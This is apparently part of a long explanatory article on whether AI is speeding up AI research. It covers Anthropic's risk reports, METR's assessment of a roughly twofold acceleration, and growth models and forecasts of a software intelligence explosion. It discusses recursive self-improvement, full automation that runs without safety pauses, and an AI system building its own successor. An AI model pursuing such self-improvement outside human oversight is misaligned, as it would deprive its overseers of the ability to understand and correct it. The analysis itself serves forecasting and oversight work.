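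In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. If Claude had done 26% of the work without taking any human time and helped with none of the rest, people would have finished 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to supervise Claude.

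Speeding up one task has already created delays elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and that staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer helps check the code, and in a retrospective test it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

### The risk report

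Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

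The private version was less definite about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

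The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How far to trust code counts and surveys

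Kwa's estimate of individual productivity hardly depends on σ, which measures how easily coding can replace other research work. If σ is 0.5, coding can't easily replace other work, and researchers spend only 17% of their time coding instead of 50%. To produce eight times the code in that time, they have to work 23 times as fast, and the hours they save raise their total output 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, coding replaces other work more easily, so they spend 83% of their time on it. They then have to code only about 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount, and their total output rises 2.9-fold.

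The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI matters much more. Kwa used 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. At 30%, the same formula gives a gain of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a task (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold. With that correction, Kwa's most detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold productivity gain, compared with 2.3- to 2.7-fold without it.

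Kwa settles on about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, partly because AI probably helps with more than code. If it makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. But the estimate could be too high, because it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and they may be writing code because it has become easy or fun.

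Surveys give higher numbers. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In informal emoji polls of staff in October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12.

A fourfold productivity gain can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, defines it strictly as employees getting as much done as if they had four hours for every working hour, including for meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may instead be thinking of coding, or of tasks that suit AI particularly well. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey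 in May.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) found that their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. In a later trial, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, and neither saving was statistically distinguishable from zero.

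METR thinks the later trial underestimates the benefit because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out, so the trials don't show that today's models give Anthropic's staff little help. They do show that people can confidently report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report partly on these grounds. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

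### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about how fast AI capabilities are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for analysing the data.

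The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is as well as how able each model is, so a model needn't take every test. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

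acceleration factor = later slope ÷ earlier slope = 1.9.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The assumption affects how many points a model earns for solving the hardest problems, which matters more as models saturate the easier tests.

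With models from all developers included, the factor falls to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, the comparison also exaggerates its later acceleration. But Anthropic's engineers were already using AI in 2025, so even an accurate ratio would understate the gain over a company with no AI.

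It is also unclear whether progress has become faster or only jumped once. Claude Mythos may have scored well because Anthropic used much more compute on it than on earlier models. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 7 more. Progress that year is about 1.5 times as fast as before, but the following year the index rises by 15 points again.

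Data from Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump without lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but a jump may account for part of the factor of 1.9.

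METR's overall conclusion draws on evidence beyond the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Outsiders cannot properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks among the omissions. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help competitors move faster.

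The assessment had other limits. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

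The doubling is still plausible. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations inflated the estimate. But the public evidence supports a range from barely any acceleration to nearly threefold, and readers have to trust METR for the narrower estimate of about twofold.

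### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

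*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a speed-up from AI alone of a factor of about 1.7. That is close to 2^0.8, the speed-up from 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply.

Researchers would need to be much more than twice as productive to double the pace of capability progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all the additional progress has to come from software. For example, if compute and software each contributed one unit of progress before, software would have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to speed up 2.5-fold to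 3-fold, and uses a range of 2-fold to 3-fold to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the required increase today may be about 10-fold. This is close to the 12 from Anthropic's informal polls, but the agreement is little extra evidence because people estimate their own productivity badly.

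It is also far above Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter. Staff may have become more productive since then, and Kwa's calculation counts only help with code. It's also possible that the pace of capability progress has less than doubled, or that something other than research labour contributed more than METR thinks.

Research compute is the main candidate. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company could also have bought more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to do so, because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and additional compute costs no more per unit, the best response in Greenblatt's formula is to increase research compute K-fold as well. Progress then speeds up by

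K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Labour supplies 55% of that gain, measured in logarithms, and compute supplies 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split gives AI 44% of the acceleration and research compute 36%, leaving 20% for other causes. For a doubling, the factors are:

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | 44% | 2^0.44 = 1.36 |
| More research compute | 36% | 2^0.36 = 1.28 |
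| Other causes | 20% | 2^0.20 = 1.15 |
| Together | 100% | 2.00 |

The 44% and METR's 80% may measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and both could be credited to AI. But Tadepalli's approach is the right one for estimating what AI would achieve with only the chips Anthropic would otherwise have had. By that estimate, AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.74.

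Tadepalli's calculation also depends on the price of additional compute. If a company has to take chips away from training or paying customers, each further increase in research compute will be more expensive, so the company will increase it by less than K. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together reaches 80% only if each doubling of research compute makes further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year.

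A larger exponent for labour would also raise AI's share, but the post cites Epoch AI figures showing that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, a formula that weights labour heavily is hard to justify.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has shown that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Compute was already growing rapidly between 2024 and 2025, and that growth helped produce the old pace of progress. Compute can explain part of an acceleration only if it rises above its earlier trend. Tadepalli's split of a doubling requires Anthropic to have about 1.74 times as much research compute as the trend would have given it.

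Public spending figures suggest a smaller increase. According to figures from You and Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending grew roughly fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, to about $6.8 billion. If that growth had continued, spending would have reached an annual rate of about $32 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The actual rate was close to $40 billion, or 1.25 times as much. With an exponent of 0.45, the extra spending makes progress only 1.1 times as fast.

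This comparison is crude because the figures include compute for customers, may not cover exactly the same costs, and measure dollars instead of computing power. Anthropic could have moved chips into research without spending more. Still, the comparison suggests that additional compute contributed less than Tadepalli's formula implies. If so, and if METR is right about the remaining 20%, AI's share would be between 44% and 80%.

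Whether the speed-up came from extra labour or extra compute affects what it shows about compute bottlenecks. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that limited compute prevents faster research, although the limits could still appear later. That inference is much weaker if a good part of Anthropic's speed-up came from giving researchers more compute. Interviews with its staff give mixed evidence. One researcher said that only ideas and compute, and no longer code, held them back, but METR did not foresee a significant shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months.

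### Whether copying, fine-tuning or retraining produced the gain

Nobody has published separate estimates for copying, fine-tuning and retraining. METR's public assessment gives no figures for individual stages of training, and the company surveys cover AI as a whole. Separating the effects would be difficult even with full access, because they multiply. If a company doubles its number of instances and also trains each one to do twice as much useful work, it has four times the labour. With only one of the changes, it would have twice the labour, so half of the final total could be credited to either one.

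Some evidence suggests that retraining has sped up AI development. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had access to Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when they had Mythos Preview, which seems to use a new and larger base model. By Kwa's square-root rule, this means productivity rose 1.5-fold within one quarter. But staff were also learning to work with agents during those months, and post-training probably improved, so we can't credit the new base model with the whole rise.

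There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Two unreleased models in METR's graph share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current pace. If the inference is right, differences in post-training had little effect in those cases, but this doesn't measure how much post-training adds to a base model. Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which he says made progress easier, but doesn't estimate how much.

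Copying is essential to all of these gains because it lets the whole staff use instances of the same model at once. In the project on supervising a stronger model, it also let agents pursue several ideas in parallel. But copying weights was just as cheap in 2024, when Anthropic's code output per engineer had not yet begun to rise. Since then, the company has become able to afford more instances, and each instance can do more useful work, an improvement that depends on fine-tuning and retraining.

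## Whether each model generation speeds up the next

Even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, its pace may not keep rising. AI might double the speed of research once, with no further acceleration, or each improvement might produce better AI researchers that find the next improvement sooner. Better software provides more research labour but also leaves harder problems to solve, and whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger.

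### The condition for continued acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two effects with an imaginary laboratory in which AI systems do all the research, each writing one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one system. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If those two doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of papers needed.

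Economists describe this with a growth model:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, L is research labour and λ is the parallelisation penalty. The new exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. L is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

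growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the growth rate doubles after 1 ÷ (λ − β) doublings of A. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, that takes five doublings.

Suppose software used to double every six months, and a new workforce of AI researchers makes progress eight times as fast at first.

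| λ − β | First doubling, months | Sixth doubling, months | First ten doublings together, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 15 |

At the old pace, ten doublings would have taken 60 months. Progress in the bottom row slows from the first day but doesn't fall back to the old pace for almost three years, after 15 doublings. A one-time speed-up could therefore make a very large difference even without any lasting acceleration.

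The formula leaves out experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only if half of λ is greater than β. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates point in opposite directions, so labour may replace compute less easily than this assumes. If so, extra labour becomes less valuable as labour becomes more plentiful, and an acceleration that starts may not last.

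### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can measure β directly, but researchers can estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It equals λ ÷ β, after any reduction in λ for limited compute. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought's rough estimate for algorithms in general is 4, because their efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number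 of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%.

None of these figures is for language models, although a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that their value is at least as high as that for image recognition. The figures also count researchers, whose average quality may have changed as the field grew. Davidson and Houlden start from the image recognition figure and adjust it five times.

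| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters, on which new methods become useful | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as easy ideas run out | 1.2 |

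The result is only just above 1. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trusted the experiments more but chose 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other adjustments in proportion, r would have been almost exactly 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown.

To allow for this uncertainty, they let r be up to three times higher or lower than their central estimate, from 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first after AI takes over research. But 58% of their assumed range lies above 1 (on a logarithmic scale), so the 60% follows almost directly from the range they chose. It is a reasonable summary of their judgement, not a measured probability.

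### The extra doubling for retraining

The basic growth model assumes that every improvement makes the AI researchers better immediately. But many improvements help only after the company has trained a new model, and a three-month training run could delay a cycle of improvement that would otherwise take weeks.

In a note for Forethought, Davidson treats progress as two steps, improving the software and retraining the model, and asks what it takes to double the speed of both. Davidson roughly estimates that software has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast, though the true number could be as low as two or above ten. Retraining also has to take half as long. A company can achieve that by using one more doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model, which brings the total to six doublings.

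The effect on the total time is easy to check. If the pace doubles every N doublings of software, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the last. With N = 5, the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second 0.87, the third 0.76, and so on. The endless sum comes to

1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/N)),

which is 7.7 units for N = 5.

| N without retraining | Total time | N with retraining | Total time | Increase |
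|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 6 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 6.3 | 30% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 71% |

Davidson estimates an increase of about 20% in the central case. Retraining matters much more in the fastest scenarios, because adding one doubling to five is a small increase, while adding one to a single doubling makes the total twice as large. Retraining doesn't prevent acceleration in any of the rows. That result depends on the company continuing to shorten its training runs, and Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if the work doesn't divide well enough among the chips.

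Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. Both start when AI has just taken over all research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. In one, each improvement takes effect immediately, as a better prompt would. In the other, the company uses half of its compute to search for better algorithms and half to keep training the model, and the AI researchers improve only as the total effective compute used to train them grows. That total barely grows at first, because the company can add little in a few weeks compared with the 100 days of training already done. It reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200.

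The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in each model. Real software would reach some limit earlier.

| N | Without retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long with 100-day runs and twice as long with 30-day runs. For the same N, the calculation with one extra doubling gives an increase of only 30%. Davidson attributes the difference to the simple calculation's assumption that companies have been shortening their runs all along, so runs are already brief by the time research is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet assumes full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take three months. The shorter delays with 30-day runs support this explanation.

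The spreadsheets also differ in how much compute goes to research, which Davidson doesn't mention as a cause of the gap. All the compute is used to search for better algorithms in the spreadsheet without retraining, but only half is in the one with it. If research goes half as fast with half the compute, that alone would turn 5 months into 10. This would explain the whole delay with 30-day runs and leave a factor of only 1.6 for the wait itself with 100-day runs. That is probably the most that splitting the compute could explain, because according to the note, software would initially double in 35 days in both spreadsheets if AI labour stayed fixed, which seems to cancel the disadvantage at the start. Part of the threefold delay may still come from sharing chips, and a company could reduce that part by giving less of its compute to training.

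The retraining spreadsheet also makes progress easier by assuming that new training adds to the compute already used to train the old model. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a version in which the company has to train each new model from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this version without giving its results, but progress would clearly be slower. With half the cluster, a new 100-day run gets half the compute of the original one, so training has to become twice as efficient just for the new model to match the old one.

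Frontier training runs have stayed at about three months while research has sped up, which in that respect is closer to the harsher model. But much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, which needs no new pretraining run. Davidson concludes that, with three-month runs, an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless post-training and lower running costs bring large gains.

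### Why the time per generation matters

A singularity is a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, shows that a singularity can happen only if the generation time, meaning the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Suppose each new generation takes 90 days, and successive generations improve the model 10-fold, 100-fold and 10,000-fold. The model's ability then grows far faster than exponentially but is still finite on any given day. If the generations instead take 90 days, 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 180 days, and ability grows without limit within that time even if each generation adds the same small amount.

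The paper argues that standard growth models overlook explosive growth of the first kind because their formula allows nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. It also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of equally able researchers. Such a model gives a lower bound on what AI research could achieve, since a company can also make its researchers smarter.

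Real training runs will always take some time, because their steps have to happen in order and somebody has to test the result. But a company might not reach the minimum time for a long while. Cutting a run from 90 days to about a day and a half takes six halvings. Davidson estimates that each halving comes with six doublings of software, for a total of 36 doublings, or a 70-billion-fold improvement. Software might reach its own limits before then.

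### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden add two quantities to the growth model: the speed-up when AI first takes over all research, and how much further software can improve before it reaches its limit. They start from the AI workforce in their earlier example, 30 fast copies for each researcher, and assume the number of chips then stays fixed.

Davidson and Houlden had several estimates of the initial speed-up besides the 15-fold figure from the growth model. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10-fold for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the result was 28-fold. A survey about how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of their compute gave 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious median of 8, with a range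 of 2 to 32.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing it with human learning. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. If the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10²⁸ operations to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. AI learning could also become more efficient than human learning, because people receive little data for the size of their brains and spend only part of the day studying anything relevant to their work. They guess that this leaves room for a further 10,000-fold to ten-billion-fold improvement.

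In total, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They acknowledge that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. The largest recorded gain they cite is a hundredfold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

Running the model many times with different values gives a 57% chance that at least three years of overall progress will happen within one year, and an 18% chance of ten years of progress. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Because the model leaves out new chips, which accounted for half of past progress, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

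These probabilities depend less on the feedback loop than they seem to. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, a sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of overall progress, and a 20-fold speed-up for ten. The last column shows the probabilities implied by Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up.

| Progress | Full model | Constant speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
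| 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the gains from feedback and the slowdown as software nears its limits roughly cancel out. Over four months, feedback nearly doubles the chance of making three years of progress, and without it there is no chance of making ten. The model therefore tends to produce short bursts of rapid progress. Someone who rejects the feedback loop but accepts an eightfold initial speed-up should still expect about four years of progress in the first year, provided the speed-up lasts.

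The median values also imply a weaker loop than the retraining note assumes. With λ at 0.6, halved to 0.3 for fixed compute, and β at 0.25, software has to double 20 times for the pace to double, compared with five times in the note. One extra doubling for retraining would add only about 5% to the total time.

When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to the full model, the chance of three years of progress in one year rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years rose from 17% to 19%. This seemingly odd increase comes from their assumption that companies lengthen their training runs again when progress slows, which lets them train more capable models and softens the slowdown.

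The forecast assumes full automation, with no pauses for safety or for people to understand what is happening. It also assumes a continuing supply of better data, although Davidson's later work for Forethought concludes that a lack of data better than human work would slow the explosion without stopping it.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, looks in current data for signs that AI progress speeds up further progress. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it up without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Progress accelerates in this way if the product of three quantities is above 1: how much software improves with more research effort, how much models improve with better software, and how much research effort increases with better models.

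The paper estimates that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so doubling effort goes with doubling efficiency. It also finds that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which the paper expresses as about 15% more effort per point.

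To estimate the third quantity, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave no measurable help at the start and uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points means that productivity doubles every 8 points, or rises about 9% a point. On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

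This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, although AI probably helps research much more per point now than it did in early 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. According to the paper, the figure is probably rising. The first quantity is just as uncertain. If software efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of threefold, as Epoch AI guesses in its essay on the subject, then research effort has to double only every 9.4 points, and the reported gain is already enough.

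But the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5, productivity has doubled only every 12 points, which is too slow even with 10-fold software progress. Individual productivity also overstates research effort, since research needs compute as well as people. And research effort may have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, each unit of effort now achieves less than the calculation assumes.

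In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Within the loop, they are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to run without people or to produce faster-than-exponential growth. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last but find none overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

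One of those reasons is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a model's training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI finds improvements only for the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55%, and no further improvement to it can cut the total below 50%. The result is what the paper calls a growth spurt, which ends when the other stage uses nearly all the compute. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

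AI might also improve quickly at the easily checked tasks in AI research but more slowly at everything else. Each model generation would still speed up the next, because that requires only the skills that improve AI, but the effects on the wider economy would be uneven.

A deeper problem for these estimates is that some methods work best in large training runs. The paper gives an extreme example in which the amount of training compute caps the gains from better algorithms, so with a fixed number of chips, even many new ideas would soon stop improving the models. In that case, every estimate of r from past data would be misleading about a software intelligence explosion.

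In another loop, the number of chips can grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. The paper describes this loop as slower than the software one but already operating. It could add to a software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself, if power, money and local politics allow. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects.

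### What the forecasters disagree about

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay and hosted a debate that show where informed people differ. In the debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about a 20% chance.

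Erdil traces the difference to the fifth premise of the argument from copying, that faster progress produces better AI researchers, who speed up progress again. An explosion with fixed compute and roughly fixed data (apart from data that AI systems generate themselves) requires this loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to expect that, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. In the growth model, r might start below 1 or soon fall below it. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

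Kokotajlo thinks that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as the need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that, whereas Erdil counts limited data among the obstacles an explosion would have to overcome. For an explosion to be more than 50% likely, both early automation and an explosion following it must be likely. If the chance of automating research early enough were 80%, the chance of an explosion following would have to be at least 63%.

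Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's position. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects automated research to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

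The change of mind rests partly on AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check, and on the view that AI research resembles those fields. The comparison fits work on making a small model train faster, but it is less convincing for choosing a research direction or predicting the outcome of a three-month training run.

Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical of METR, describing it as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Even if the finding is right, a doubling fits all three rows of the first table equally well. It supports the premise that AI labour speeds up research but is little evidence either way on whether the pace will keep rising.

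Some objections to Patel's essay addressed a claim it doesn't make. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one reader who uses AI at work every day says they have seen nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel replies that today's models do lack basic learning abilities and cannot automate all office work. But the essay's prediction is about AI research, where a company could automate the work of removing those weaknesses before it automates most other jobs.

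Forecasts from before these debates were mostly more cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experts gave 20%. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model, listed among METR's research notes, to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would meet Kokotajlo's first condition, but Erdil could still be right that its successors would run out of improvements before they produced an explosion.
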